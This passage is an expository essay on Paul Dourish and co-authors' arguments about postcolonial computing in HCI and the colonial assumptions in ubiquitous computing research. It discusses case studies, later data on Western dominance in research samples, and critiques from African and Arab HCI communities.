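# Paul Dourish on postcolonial computing and the colonial impulse in ubiquitous computing

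## The two papers and the fields they addressed

Postcolonial computing is an approach to studying technology design that takes its questions from postcolonial studies, the scholarship on colonial rule and its aftermath. Irani, Vertesi and colleagues (2010) proposed it in *Postcolonial Computing*, a paper at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and how to design for them. The computer scientist Paul Dourish was one of the five authors. Dourish and Mainwaring (2012) then made a related argument in *Ubicomp's Colonial Impulse*, at the conference of another field, ubiquitous computing. They remark in their opening line that their readers, designers and engineers, do not think about colonialism much. Writers on AI ethics have since drawn on both papers, though neither is about artificial intelligence.

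### The authors

Dourish earned his first degree, in artificial intelligence and computer science, from the University of Edinburgh, and a doctorate in computer science from University College London. He held research posts at Apple and Rank Xerox EuroPARC, and a senior one in the Computer Science Laboratory at Xerox PARC in Palo Alto, before joining the University of California, Irvine, where his appointments are in informatics and anthropology. He studies how people understand information technology as well as what it does. He and his students mostly use ethnography, which involves long fieldwork observing the people under study and taking part in their activities. On his home page, Dourish writes that he spends "barely any time" on programming any more, and names feminist epistemology and decolonial critique among the bodies of theory he draws on.

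In 2025 SIGCHI, the professional society for HCI, gave Dourish its lifetime research award. UC Irvine's announcement, *Paul Dourish Receives SIGCHI Lifetime Research Award* (2025), lists postcolonial computing among his recent subjects. Winners are invited to speak at CHI, in one of the few slots that nobody reviews beforehand. In *Biting the Hand that Feeds You*, Dourish recalls that he found earlier winners' autobiographical talks uninspiring, and he spoke on "legitimacy traps" in HCI instead.

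His co-authors in 2010 came from several disciplines. Lilly Irani has two computer science degrees from Stanford and a doctorate in informatics from Irvine. In her staff profile, UC San Diego's *Lilly Irani*, she describes herself as an ethnographer of work who specialises in the politics of high-tech work in South Asian development. Kavita Philip, now at the University of British Columbia, moved from physics to a doctorate in science and technology studies. She was the member of the group who had written a history of empire, *Civilizing Natures* (Philip, 2004), which examined science, technology and administration in colonial India from the 1850s to the 1930s and argued that colonialism shaped nineteenth-century science as much as science supported colonialism. Janet Vertesi is a sociologist of science and technology. According to Princeton CITP's *Janet Vertesi*, she studies the teams that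 run NASA's robotic spacecraft and also publishes on technologies in transnational settings. Rebecca Grinter had long experience with HCI's empirical methods. According to Georgia Tech's *Beki Grinter*, she had worked at Bell Laboratories and in the same Xerox PARC laboratory as Dourish.

Scott Mainwaring, Dourish's co-author on the 2012 paper, worked on interaction and experience research at Intel Labs. He and Dourish had been publishing together since 2007, on computing in cities and on online gaming in China. Dourish lists two related works in *Publications*. One is his own 2010 article on "computational thinking" and the postcolonial. The other is "Postcolonial Computing: A Tactical Survey", a longer treatment that Philip, Irani and Dourish published in 2012 in a journal of science and technology studies.

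### Design for development

The standard approach in HCI is user-centred design, which builds systems around their users' needs. Designers identify likely users, study what they do, turn the findings into requirements, and produce and revise designs until one meets them. By 2010 a growing number of researchers were applying this approach in poorer countries, under the label HCI4D (HCI for development). HCI4D overlaps with ICT4D, the wider body of research on information and communication technology for international development.

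Practitioners acknowledged that the work had run into trouble. Irani and colleagues recount that systems that work well in the United States can fail completely in Japan or South Africa, and that a picture of a button on a screen is strange to somebody who has seen few computers. Starting from the individual user was also awkward, and some researchers working where money was scarce and social ties were close proposed designing for communities instead.

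Development engineers had faced similar problems decades before HCI4D existed. Irani and colleagues cite the sociologist Madeleine Akrich's example of a lightbulb that European designers made for use in Africa. The designers sealed the parts together so that users could not damage them, which looked sensible for places without much technical infrastructure. But the power source was sometimes far from the room that needed light, and the bulb was useless there because the sealing kept anyone on the spot from adapting it to reach the power.

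Failures of this kind gave rise to the Appropriate Technology movement of the 1970s and 1980s. Its supporters held that small technologies, fitted to local needs, skills, materials and infrastructure, would do more good than large engineering schemes. Fitness for purpose is also the central principle of user-centred design, so Irani and colleagues are not surprised that HCI researchers turned to development. But they complain that these researchers still imagined their methods as universal, even after coming to accept that HCI's products reflect a particular culture.

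### Weiser's programme

Ubiquitous computing, or ubicomp, is a research programme that began in the late 1980s at Xerox PARC and other laboratories. Dourish describes its founding vision as a world in which people would mainly use many small devices, worn, carried or embedded in their surroundings, and would use desktop computers much less. The programme's best-known advocate was Mark Weiser, who managed PARC's Computer Science Laboratory. Reeves (2013), in *Building the Future with Envisioning*, traces the public statement of the vision to Weiser's 1991 *Scientific American* article, "The Computer for the 21st Century".

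Weiser wanted the change for social reasons. Takayama (2017) quotes his complaint that personal computers "took people away from other people", and from the world around them. He saw ubicomp as the third paradigm of computing, after the personal computer, and hoped that it would repair the isolation personal computers had caused. The programme that Dourish and Mainwaring would connect with empire therefore had humane aims, and their criticism does not depend on denying this. They regard ubicomp as fundamentally a conceptual project, a new way of relating technology, space and action, so they think Weiser's early work still matters although its devices are obsolete. Dourish and Grinter had both worked at the laboratory that Weiser once managed.

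### Postcolonial, decolonial, coloniality

Postcolonial studies began as the study of former colonies and the effects of colonial rule on them. According to Irani and colleagues, its scholars soon found themselves studying the broader question of how history has changed the conditions under which cultures meet. Most formal empires are gone, but the distribution of wealth and political influence they helped create still affects who can deal with whom, and on what terms.

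This is the basis for the authors' statement that "we all find ourselves in postcolonial conditions", in Sweden and China as much as in India, Britain or Kenya. Their material evidence is that cheap labour and mineral extraction in Asia and Africa underlie the falling price of computers sold worldwide. They also point to language in which some peoples are still described as needing enlightenment, civilisation or development. These examples support the claim that everybody, including the miner and the laptop buyer, is part of the same history, but not that everybody is equally placed in it. For a designer in California, "postcolonial" therefore describes their own country as well as other people's.

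The related terms *coloniality* and *decolonial* recur in the later debate. Coloniality, a term that goes back to the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, means patterns of power and knowledge that outlast formal colonial rule. A ranking of peoples by race can survive independence by centuries, as can the assumption that European knowledge is universal. Decolonial thought, much of it Latin American in origin, aims to undo these patterns. Postcolonial scholarship grew more out of the study of the British and French empires and has tended to concentrate on analysis. Writers do not always observe this distinction. Dourish and Mainwaring list "postcolonialism" as a keyword of their paper, but their abstract promises strategies for "decolonizing" the methods of ubicomp. Others have distinguished the two more sharply, including Syed Mustafa Ali, who proposed "decolonial computing" as an alternative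 to postcolonial computing.

### Science and technology studies

The other main source for both papers is science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make scientific knowledge and technologies. A classic of the field, Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's *Laboratory Life*, examines how facts take shape in a laboratory. Dourish and Mainwaring illustrate the process with a chemistry example, which begins with the observation that a certain person, on a certain day, saw the contents of a particular test tube turn bluish. Step by step, the day, the person and the tube drop out of the account, leaving a general statement about how copper sulphate forms.

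Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, drew on cases like these in a 1988 article to argue that all knowledge is *situated*, meaning that it comes from somebody, somewhere, with a limited view. Leaving that person out of the account only makes the limits harder to see. She held that "only partial perspective promises objective vision", a line that Dourish and Mainwaring quote. Objectivity in this sense means saying where one stands and being answerable for what one sees from there, so Haraway was not claiming that one opinion is as good as another. The idea matters for design because a designer's description of "the user" is also knowledge produced by a particular person in a particular place.

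### What Dourish had argued before

Dourish had raised colonial history at CHI four years before the paper on postcolonial computing, in an argument about how the conference judged fieldwork. In *Implications for Design*, Dourish (2006) began by noting that ethnographic papers in HCI nearly always closed with a section headed "Implications for Design". Papers without one seemed to get worse reviews, though he said his evidence for this was informal. The convention reflected the idea that in fieldwork the ethnographer's job is to go somewhere, collect facts about users and bring them back for designers to build on.

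He objected that this turns ethnography into a toolbox for data collection and loses the analysis, since what a fieldworker learns comes out of an encounter and depends on who the fieldworker is and how people receive that person. He borrowed the anthropologist Diana Forsythe's remark that an ethnographer is not a tape recorder. He also objected to the implied ranking of disciplines, with designers as gatekeepers who decide whether social research has been worth doing. The arrangement ranks the people under study lower still, placing them outside design altogether as recipients of what others have made. Yet people go on adapting technologies after the designers have finished. HCI tended to see this as a sign of poor design, a gap between the system and its use that better fieldwork would close, whereas Dourish saw the gap as "where all the interesting stuff happens".

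His best example is a study of the internet in Trinidad by Daniel Miller and Don Slater. Many Trinidadians lived abroad, and people used the internet to keep up the family and social contact that being "Trini" meant to them. The study has little to offer a designer who wants a list of features, but it undermines the assumption, common among designers at the time, that a "virtual" world exists apart from everyday life. Such a finding can alter many designs at once. Dourish accepted that studies could make recommendations, but denied that these were the right measure of a study's worth. He granted that some projects that closely paired fieldwork with design, such as a well-known one on air traffic control at Lancaster, had succeeded at both.

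Towards the end of the paper, Dourish turned to anthropology's past. Early anthropologists relied on reports from travellers and colonial officers, but colonial administrators later relied on anthropologists to explain the peoples they governed. Dourish drew on a comparison by Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had worked at Xerox. Administrators wanted objective, ready-to-use accounts of native life, and corporate design teams want the same kind of account of their users. The comparison concerns what each group asks of the researcher. It does not show that product teams have anything like a colonial government's power over the people they study, and Dourish did not claim that it did. He had nonetheless linked design research to colonial knowledge by 2006, if only in passing.

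His other line of criticism, which he developed from 2007 with the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, was about ubicomp's relation to the future. They noticed that researchers were still invoking Weiser's vision well into the century it was supposed to describe, and still placing it just ahead. Bell and Dourish called this the "proximate future", a world of abundant technology that is always about to arrive. Placing the vision there lets researchers leave the awkward parts to whoever implements it, and it also hides what has already happened. In Singapore and South Korea, they found dense networks, mobile phones and electronic road tolls in daily use. This looked to them like ubiquitous computing, in a form that researchers at an American laboratory in the 1980s had not pictured.

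In *Divining a Digital Future*, the book that followed in 2011, Dourish and Bell call the vision a myth, meaning a story that gives a research field its purpose rather than a falsehood. Such stories describe what technology can do for people, where it will go and which needs it will meet. Dourish and Bell contrast the myth with the "mess" of any working technology, which includes the cables and duct tape behind the panel as well as the standards committees, regulators and marketers. The mess also includes disagreement, because different groups in different places already hold different ideas of what a given technology is. If that is right, a single future proposed for everybody must reflect the ideas of particular people, and the two papers examine who those people are.

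Irani and colleagues claim that all design, even design that is taken to be general, belongs to a particular culture and is shaped by unequal power. Dourish and Mainwaring claim that ubicomp is based on ideas about knowledge and progress that it shares with the scientific institutions of empire.

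## The 2010 argument: design methods are local and shaped by power

In the 2010 paper, Irani and colleagues criticized the assumption that HCI's everyday methods are universal. Designers felt free to use a usability test or a procedure for gathering requirements anywhere, because it didn't seem tied to a particular place. Irani and colleagues argue that these methods do come from particular places, and depend on habits and institutions that people elsewhere may not share.

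Dourish and his co-authors do not see the local character of design methods as a defect to fix. Designers who recognise that their own practice is one among several can start asking what else might count as good design.

The paper makes this case through four examples concerning culture, development, economic power and knowledge. Some come from the authors' fieldwork and others from published histories.

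### The four cases

One author spent a summer interning at a multinational company that was developing a sensor network to help elderly people stay in their own homes. The company was considering selling it in Brazil, Russia, India and China, which share an economic label but little else. It had little money for travel, so it sent the intern to immigrant families in and around a mid-sized American town, expecting each family to reflect its home country's ideas about health and ageing. But the families called themselves American in some situations and foreign in others, and their everyday lives involved people and technologies in several countries.

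Irani and colleagues call the company's assumption a *taxonomic* view of culture, which sorts people into groups with fixed traits. Its best-known proponent is Geert Hofstede, who compares nations along a set of dimensions and describes culture as "software for the mind". Irani and colleagues cite studies in which such dimensions poorly explained conflict or differences in technology use. They add that designers can learn little about a particular user from a national average, and that a description of traits at one moment cannot account for change, even though designers usually introduce a system to change something. Software for small loans, for instance, can alter who has power in a village or household.

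Dourish and his co-authors prefer a *generative* view, in which culture is a way of interpreting the world that people keep producing as they deal with one another. One person takes part in many cultures, including those of a profession, a class and a family. Designers would then ask how a device acquires meaning for people, rather than which traits it has to match. But emigrants are the people least likely to fit a national average, so the case is a weak test of Hofstede. Dourish and his co-authors accept that studying a diaspora cannot replace studying people in the home country.

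The case about development comes from India, where an American health charity, which the paper calls HealthWorks, wanted to create a market for household water filters among the poor. It hired an Indian design consultancy to test prototypes in people's homes. The lead designer expected to recruit people who were "fairly poor", drank from "the dirty river" and were often ill. The team drove hundreds of kilometres between villages but met few such people. Most villagers seemed content with their water or even proud of it. Many villagers did complain of illness from excess fluoride in their wells, which the filters could not remove. "Where is the poverty?!" one designer cried at a debriefing. The team relaxed its criteria until it had enough participants, and HealthWorks did not address the fluoride problem.

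HealthWorks had a practical reason to filter bacteria rather than fluoride, since it usually adapted products from richer markets, and cheap bacterial filters already existed there. A fluoride filter would have needed longer research, for a problem that looked less universal. Local activists, meanwhile, were demanding public infrastructure to deal with the fluoride. Irani and colleagues compare this with the anthropologist James Ferguson's account of Lesotho, where World Bank reports recommended agricultural technology to farmers who had lost their arable land to Dutch settlers. In both places, a development agency treated a political problem as a technical one. Irani and colleagues also draw on the anthropologist Arturo Escobar, who argued that development projects tend to repeat colonial patterns of trade, in which finished goods move from rich countries to people whom the projects treat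 as consumers. They claim that this makes dependency possible, not that it always disempowers the recipients.

A defender of user-centred design could reply that HealthWorks failed to practise it, since the method tells designers to start from users' needs. "Postcolonial Computing" anticipates this objection and answers that the available technology and the charity's strategy had fixed the solution before any designer met a villager. This answer is persuasive about who controls a design brief, but it is weaker evidence against the methods themselves, because ordinary fieldwork uncovered the fluoride problem.

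The economic example comes from Brazil, which in the 1970s and 1980s gave incentives to companies that designed and manufactured computers in the country. One of them, Unitron, reverse-engineered Apple's Macintosh and built a compatible machine, the "Mac de periferia" (Mac of the periphery). Apple had no intellectual property protection for the Macintosh in Brazil, but it used its economic strength to pressure the government and others, and work that Brazilians had seen as anti-colonial came to count as piracy. HCI prizes novelty, but for Unitron much of the value lay in showing that Brazilians could build such a machine at all. Irani and colleagues conclude that economic power helps determine what counts as legitimate design.

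Apple had faced a similar accusation in 1989, when Xerox sued it for allegedly copying the Star, a computer from Xerox PARC. In their 2012 companion article, Philip, Irani and Dourish recall the lawsuit and suggest that the story is well known because people familiar with PARC could spread it in powerful networks, while the makers of many other copied technologies could not. The lawsuit also shows that companies fight over copying within rich countries, so the Brazilian dispute was partly ordinary commercial rivalry.

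The last case is a Skype call in February 2009. The ten participants were working on an Australian government-funded project to let Aboriginal knowledge authorities teach university classes from their homelands. A researcher suggested that one participant, a Yolngu woman, might discuss a story called the Turtle dreaming with her brother on camera. She was open to the idea but saw difficulties. Yolngu brothers and sisters observe a rule of avoidance. She was also on the land of her *mari*, a grandmother in the Yolngu kinship system, and said that "we don't have the authority to tell the Turtle dreaming here". They could tell it at their home settlement, but the mobile signal there was poor and satellite phone delay made video calls awkward.

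Irani and colleagues point out that design methods are largely ways of making knowledge portable. Designers carry what they learn about users back to the office, then pass it on to the people who build the system. The Yolngu woman's right to tell a story depended on kinship and place, and telling it also depended on a network connection. In any design project, Irani and colleagues say, knowledge comes from particular people whose right to speak rests on some kind of authority, and they warn against treating this as peculiar to indigenous knowledge.

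### Engagement, articulation and translation

"Postcolonial Computing" then divides the design process into engagement, articulation and translation. In engagement, designers come to understand an activity through contact with people. Articulation turns that understanding into requirements, and translation turns the requirements into technology. The sequence is close to the usual one, but the new names are meant to prompt questions about power and history that "requirements capture" does not.

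The paper's main example of engagement is Participatory Design, in which workers help to imagine and specify the technology they will use. It developed mainly in Scandinavia, where unions have long taken part in workplace decisions. Irani and colleagues argue that when it works, it does so because it draws on that tradition, not because it is inherently better than other methods. Researchers have had difficulty reproducing it in other political cultures and among workers without unions. This example is the paper's most direct support for its thesis because it concerns a well-regarded method. Usability testing relies on people accepting a detached scientific observer, which communities that researchers have exploited may refuse to do.

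The 2010 paper suggests treating engagement as an encounter, more like a conversation than a recipe. Designers should notice who is present, who is missing, and what each side thinks it is giving and receiving. The paper cites Cori Hayden's study of bioprospecting in Mexico, where scientists from American and European drug companies looked for the active ingredients in traditional remedies. The exchange broke down partly because the companies saw the knowledge as something to license, while the other side understood it as tradition and spiritual practice.

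Articulation produces documents, such as task diagrams and "personas", invented characters who represent typical users. People who never met the users then interpret these documents according to their own training. The paper's example is One Laptop per Child (OLPC), a project that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started to supply cheap, rugged laptops to poor children. Its planners described the developing world by what it lacked, above all the personal computer. They also assumed individual ownership. Critics thought families or communities might make better owners, but the small keys and styling made the laptop hard for anyone but a child to use comfortably.

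Philip, Irani and Dourish examine how OLPC raised money. The project had planned to sell laptops to governments, but many withdrew because of the cost or the risk. It then asked donors in wealthy countries to buy one laptop for themselves and another for a child. A thirty-second advertisement showed Asian and African children doing manual labour, then a boy firing an automatic weapon at bottles while the narrator said "Kids learn fast". It closed with boys in collared shirts absorbed in their laptops. It didn't explain why the children were working, or whether the boy firing the weapon was caught up in a conflict over something like water. The criticism concerns how OLPC presented the need. Neither paper measures what children did with the laptops, and OLPC might still have helped some of them despite its crude account of poverty.

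Irani and colleagues play on two meanings of *translation*. In language it means putting something into different terms, and in geometry it means moving a figure without altering it. People who treat a method as portable assume that meaning stays the same when they move it. Irani and colleagues reply that somebody always chooses which facts about people's lives will become statements about technology, and that the choice serves a purpose, but they give no procedure for choosing well.

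### Tactics

Philip, Irani and Dourish consider what to do but are wary of proposing another method. They instead propose five "tactics", meaning local, improvised responses to domination. They deny that postcolonial computing is "an etiquette handbook for culturally 'ignorant' designers". Such a handbook would assume that Western design is culture-free and only needs adjusting for places that have culture, and in their view no culture-free design process exists. They also reject the idea that design "there" differs fundamentally from design "here", since both contain conflicting practices.

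They start with the conditions that make a device possible. The article pairs a photograph of two girls using an OLPC laptop with a photograph of the women on the assembly line that made it, whose work HCI research rarely mentions. The next tactic is to look at what is excluded as rules form about what counts as proper technical work, again using Unitron as the example.

A third tactic, for when somebody explains a problem by cultural difference, is to examine the technology and the culture with equal scepticism and then question the line between them. The paper describes Erin, a business analyst at a large American internet company, whose colleagues in India were looking for customers to upgrade. The American team disliked their choices but could not explain what a good choice was, so it gave them tightly specified numerical tasks instead. Erin concluded that the Indians were "strong at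 math" and weaker at gut judgment. The story suggests that headquarters had turned its own unstated taste into a standard, although the paper gives only Erin's side.

The authors add, as a corollary, that indigenous technology should have the same standing as Western science. They discuss *jugaad*, an Indian word for improvised solutions, such as a postal service that prints an e-mail and delivers it by hand for ten rupees. Indian business groups have promoted jugaad as a national talent, and the authors ask what people gain by describing it that way.

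The fourth tactic is to look for knowledge moving towards rich countries, even where it seems to spread outwards from them. The Warumungu people of Australia helped to develop a digital archive that grants access according to kinship, so its contents are neither public nor private. Much Western debate about digital property takes the distinction between public and private for granted. Dourish and his co-authors do not recommend exporting the archive as a wiser model, because that would repeat the mistake they are criticising.

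The last tactic is to start from particular circumstances instead of adding them later to a supposedly general model. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, software developers buy human labour as though it were computation. Technology media defended the low pay by saying that many workers did the tasks for fun and that the rest presumably lived in poorer countries. A survey found that 15 per cent relied on the income at least sometimes to make ends meet, and that a larger share of these workers were in the United States.

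The tactics help investigators generate questions but give them no way to tell when a suspicion is wrong. Anyone who looks for excluded work or hidden labour will nearly always find some. "Postcolonial Computing" says that it uses its stories "anecdotally".

### Counting who takes part

Irani and colleagues chose their four cases from what they call "the revealing fringes" of design fieldwork and history. Such cases can expose an assumption, but four are too few to show how many projects share it. Other researchers have since supplied some numbers.

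*The Politics of Titling* (Kou, Gray and colleagues, 2018) analysed 306 CHI papers from 2013 to 2016. According to *Challenges and Paradoxes in Decolonising HCI* (Lazem, Giglitto and colleagues, 2021), the analysis found that papers on Western and non-Western settings had different patterns of titles, and that authors writing about non-Western settings had to describe their context in more detail. Describing the context is good practice, but expecting less of it in Western studies lets readers treat findings about Americans as findings about people in general.

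*How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) is the largest count of participants by country. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The researchers went through 3,269 CHI papers from 2016 to 2020 and found 2,768 that reported studies with people. Only 39 per cent of these stated the participants' country or gave enough information to infer it. Of the samples in those papers, 73 per cent were Western, from countries with less than 12 per cent of the world's population. More than half of all countries supplied no sample. India supplied 57, about a fifth of the number its population would predict, and Finland supplied 18, nearly seventeen times the number its population would predict. The non-Western proportion rose from 16 per cent in 2016 to 30 per cent in 2020. The true Western share is probably above 73 per cent, because authors seldom named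 the country when readers would assume it was the United States.

To produce these figures, Linxen and colleagues had to take a taxonomic view of culture, sorting countries into Western and non-Western. They acknowledge that countries are not homogeneous. Their count is a good guide to where researchers recruit, but a poor guide to whose experience they record, because the immigrant families in the sensor study would have been counted as just another American sample.

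Western dominance varies across neighbouring fields. In human-robot interaction, *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) found that 203 of the 272 studies with a stated location, or 75 per cent, took place in Western countries. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) gives a figure of 84 per cent for papers at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, between 2018 and 2022. At ICWSM, a conference on the web and social media, only 37 per cent of papers relied solely on Western data. The measures differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Western dominance is not inevitable in computing research.

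More recent figures for CHI cover authors instead of participants. Mayer and Freeman's *Insights Into Submitting Authors of the Papers Track* reports 6,725 submissions to the 2026 conference. When each submission is divided proportionally among its authors' countries, the United States accounts for about 31 per cent, China for 16 per cent and all of Africa for 0.3 per cent. Authors' locations are a rough guide to participants', since Linxen and colleagues found that 81 per cent of papers drew participants from an author's own country. China's share complicates a simple contrast between a Western centre and everywhere else.

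None of these counts directly tests the claim about methods, because HCI could recruit in every country and still use the same procedures everywhere. Nigatu, Shahid and colleagues (2026) come closer in *UnWEIRDing Peer Review in Human–Computer Interaction*, which reports on four focus groups with 16 researchers who had published or reviewed work on the Global South. Participants described pressure to put the country's name in the title, to over-explain the setting and to prove that their findings generalised. One said that prominent HCI venues favoured large amounts of data even for problems that suited ethnography. Another had to justify not examining caste in a study in Pakistan, because a reviewer believed that all research on South Asia must do so. Irani and colleagues had criticised this taxonomic view in 2010.

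The focus groups have obvious limits. Having experienced biased reviews was one reason people were invited, and ten of the 16 participants reported it. Thirteen worked in North America. There was no comparison group, which matters because authors who study Americans also face questions about generalisability. Some participants who had overseen reviewing said that Global South reviewers made such comments too, so nationality alone does not explain the attitude.

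### Views from AfriCHI and ArabHCI

Researchers in Africa and the Arab world have built their own HCI communities, AfriCHI and ArabHCI. AfriCHI's conference organisers have tried to change academic habits as well as research topics. Community elders presented their own design work, and panels sat in circles to avoid separating experts from the audience. Lazem and colleagues, who worked in Egypt, Nigeria, Namibia and Britain and included founders of both communities, asked how members regarded decolonisation. They sent an anonymous online survey to AfriCHI's 2016 and 2018 committee members and to organisers of ArabHCI events. Seventeen of the 45 people from AfriCHI replied, as did three of the six from ArabHCI. Twelve of the AfriCHI respondents replied only after someone they knew sent them a personal message.

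Twenty replies are too few to represent two regions, and the researchers did not check their interpretations with the respondents. They drew on the survey, published work and their own experience to describe three dilemmas they call paradoxes.

The *terminology* paradox concerns whether to use the word "decolonisation". Nineteen of the 20 respondents knew the word, but Lazem and colleagues know of no equivalent in the dominant Arab or African languages. Researchers who use it adopt a vocabulary from Western universities and may seem to be accusing their Western partners. Those who avoid it may have to express their concerns through other Western frameworks, such as ICT4D. Because of a survey error, respondents could answer both the questions about decolonisation and those about "local knowledge", instead of just one set, and some answers differed in tone. One respondent did not want to impose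 a decolonisation lens on all African research, but did want support for research that emphasised local knowledge.

The *ethical* paradox arises because local researchers often pursue independence with Western money and through Western journals. Two of the authors had earlier worked on a project to preserve the songs and poems of Egyptian Bedouins. Local designers were supposed to lead it, but they said that the funders or the academics had the most power and gained the most. Survey respondents wanted to keep Western knowledge, which several saw as a complement to their own. One remarked that "we don't need to reinvent the wheel".

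The paper uses the term *micro-colonisation* for cases where local researchers reproduce colonial attitudes at home. It suggests this is more likely when people think that colonialism is over or that knowledge is independent of place. One respondent saw no need for lessons in decolonisation because AI research "is the same everywhere". In the Bedouin project, some local designers had shown little empathy for a culturally distant community.

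Lazem and colleagues, writing from a decolonial computing perspective, argue that postcolonial work in HCI tends to "neutralise" questions of power. That is too sweeping for the 2010 paper, which discusses Apple's pressure on Brazil and the World Bank's loan conditions. The criticism is stronger for research partnerships, where Irani and colleagues tell designers to notice who takes part but say little about who holds the grant or whose career the publication advances.

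Four of the 2010 paper's five authors were then at Irvine and the fifth was at Georgia Tech. By their own reasoning, postcolonial computing is also local knowledge, formed in American universities and published at a conference where American authors are heavily represented. A researcher in Windhoek has as much reason to question its vocabulary as to question Participatory Design, although its local origins do not make postcolonial computing wrong. Handing the work to local researchers would not be enough either, since a designer from Cairo may also be an outsider among the Bedouins.

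## The 2012 argument: what ubiquitous computing shares with empire

The 2010 paper drew its evidence from designers who crossed borders. Dourish and Mainwaring turned to ubiquitous computing, whose researchers seldom thought of themselves as dealing with other countries. They expected these researchers, if they connected colonialism with computing at all, to think of neighbouring work such as ICT4D. But they argued that colonialism affects how researchers throughout ubiquitous computing think, talk and work.

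### Kew Gardens and rubber

Colonialism was partly about territory, and one of the two authors remembers British classrooms where maps still showed the Empire in pink. It was also a system of trade. Dourish and Mainwaring focus on colonialism as a "knowledge enterprise", whose lasting institutions include museums, archives and libraries.

Dourish and Mainwaring use the example of Kew Gardens in London, which in the Victorian period was the hub of a worldwide network of botanical gardens. Its botanists collected and classified plants, studied where each would grow, and sent seeds, techniques and trained staff to the colonies. In 1876 Kew sponsored the smuggling of rubber seeds out of Brazil. Botanists grew the trees at Kew and then in Ceylon, Singapore and Malaya, where the Kew-trained Henry Ridley found better ways of tapping them and gave planters seedlings and methods. Drawing on Lucile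 Brockway's work, Dourish and Mainwaring report that Latin America produced 98 per cent of the world's rubber at the start of the twentieth century, and that by 1919 Southeast Asia produced 99 per cent.

Trade figures confirm the reversal, but both percentages look too high. *A survey of the trade in rubber manufactured goods* puts 1919 output at 285,225 tons from plantations, 34,285 from Brazil and 7,350 from Africa and Central America. Plantations therefore had about 87 per cent of the total, and still only about 95 per cent in 1928. For the earlier period, Frank and Musacchio's *The International Natural Rubber Market, 1870-1930* gives Brazil almost 90 per cent of sales. Lock's *The Trade In Wild Rubber* puts Brazil's share before the plantations at about half, and describes growing exports from the Congo and Lagos in the 1890s. According to Frank and Musacchio, plantation rubber overtook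 Brazilian wild rubber in about 1913.

Their history also shows that the transfer required more than botany. Commercial planting in the Malay States began only in 1895 and grew slowly until the car industry needed tyres and investors in London bought shares in plantation companies. The estates also relied on cheap colonial labour. Around 1910, the reported investment per tapper was £210 in Asia and £337 in Brazil. Dourish and Mainwaring acknowledge that Kew's science was inseparable from state and commercial interests, but because they study empire as knowledge, they pay less attention to capital and labour.

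They are interested in Kew because specimens from everywhere came there, so its botanists could compare them, fit them into a single classification and treat the whole globe as one field to manage.

### The five ideas

Dourish and Mainwaring list five ideas that they find both in this enterprise and in ubicomp. Together, these ideas are what they mean by "colonial":

1. Knowledge and the bases of innovation are unevenly distributed, and the goal is to help knowledge move from centres of power, whether colonial hubs or research laboratories, to places that lack it.
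2. In those places, the knowledgeable or powerful should bring about progress on behalf of the people whom it will affect.
3. Knowledge and representations are universal, so a scheme that somebody develops in one place will work just as well anywhere else.
4. Reductive representation, and hence counting and statistics, is the way to compare, evaluate, understand and predict the world.
5. The present in centres of power is an early form of the future that awaits other regions.

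The first two appear in ubicomp as what the authors call the *logic of lack*. They take the pattern from the language of international development, in which a "developing" country lacks something that rich countries have, wants it, and is on its way to getting it. Researchers put the rest of the world in the same position when they match a problem "over there" with a solution they have "here". People outside the laboratory then seem to lack imagination and agency as well as technology, as if they could not conceive of what they will want tomorrow, let alone make it.

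Many ubicomp researchers, however, built things for themselves. Xerox PARC was known for the rule "build what you use and use what you build". Dourish and Mainwaring reply that this still treats researchers as typical people whose current problems everyone else will soon have.

The logic of lack caused practical problems that the field already knew about. Designers of domestic technology often misunderstood homes because they saw them as deficient but basically the same kind of place as offices. Some researchers set up "living labs" to bring their inventions closer to daily life, but a living lab is still a separate place where researchers can control whatever is unruly. The phrase "user needs" has a similar effect because it divides people into users and non-users, and implies that anyone without the technology will eventually use it.

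The belief in universality is clearest in context-aware computing, which aims to make devices respond to where people are and what they are doing. To make a phone behave differently in a cinema and a kitchen, a programmer needs one scheme that can describe both. The scheme fixes in advance which differences between places the system can register, and it hides the viewpoint of whoever chose them. Dourish and Mainwaring therefore object that ubicomp translates even local difference into a universal code. But devices need some shared code to exchange information, so the objection is strongest when the people a scheme describes cannot change it.

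Dourish and Mainwaring begin their discussion of counting by noting that the word "statistics" comes from "state" and that British administrators in India developed fingerprinting to manage identity. They then borrow the anthropologist Daniel Miller's term *virtualism* to describe how powerful institutions remake the world to fit abstract models. Their example is the structural adjustment programmes of the 1970s and 1980s, in which the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank required borrowers to open their economies to foreign investment and cut back their welfare states. In their view, this made the economies more like the markets in the lenders' mathematical models.

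The parallel in ubicomp is activity recognition, in which software infers from sensor readings what somebody is doing. Researchers who treat this as a data-mining problem assume that solving it numerically also solves it in the world of actions. Software could correctly label a stretch of readings "cooking" without detecting whether the person was doing a chore, a paid job or a favour. This is a good reason to be cautious about what such labels mean, but it does not make counting colonial in itself. Linxen and colleagues, for example, needed statistics to show how few countries supply HCI's research participants.

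The fifth idea concerns the future. Ubicomp researchers often begin papers by saying that "we" will soon face some problem, such as keeping data consistent across the many devices we all carry. Dourish and Mainwaring ask how that future became inevitable, and whose day researchers mean by "everyday life". They quote Lucy Suchman's discussion of a remark she heard on the radio, that the future arrives sooner in Silicon Valley. Suchman connects the remark with the anthropologist Johannes Fabian's criticism of writers who place distant peoples at an earlier point in history, although those peoples are the writers' contemporaries. Dourish and Mainwaring add that asking what to build tomorrow blinds researchers to their "ongoing responsibilities for what we built yesterday".

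### Google's mission statement

Dourish and Mainwaring examine Google's stated mission to "organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful" to show that these habits extend beyond ubicomp. Organising the world's information requires a central point from which to survey it, and they compare Google's position with London's in the British Empire. "Useful" suggests to them that information is a raw material that somebody must put to work before it has its full value. They also notice that people call Google universal but regard Baidu, a comparable service, as specifically Chinese, even though Google adapts its products to different countries.

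The mission also turns information that people want to withhold into a problem. The authors contrast the internet saying "information wants to be free" with the work of Kimberly Christen, who helped build the Warumungu archive. The archive's access rules exist partly to protect people from knowledge that could bring them ritual harm.

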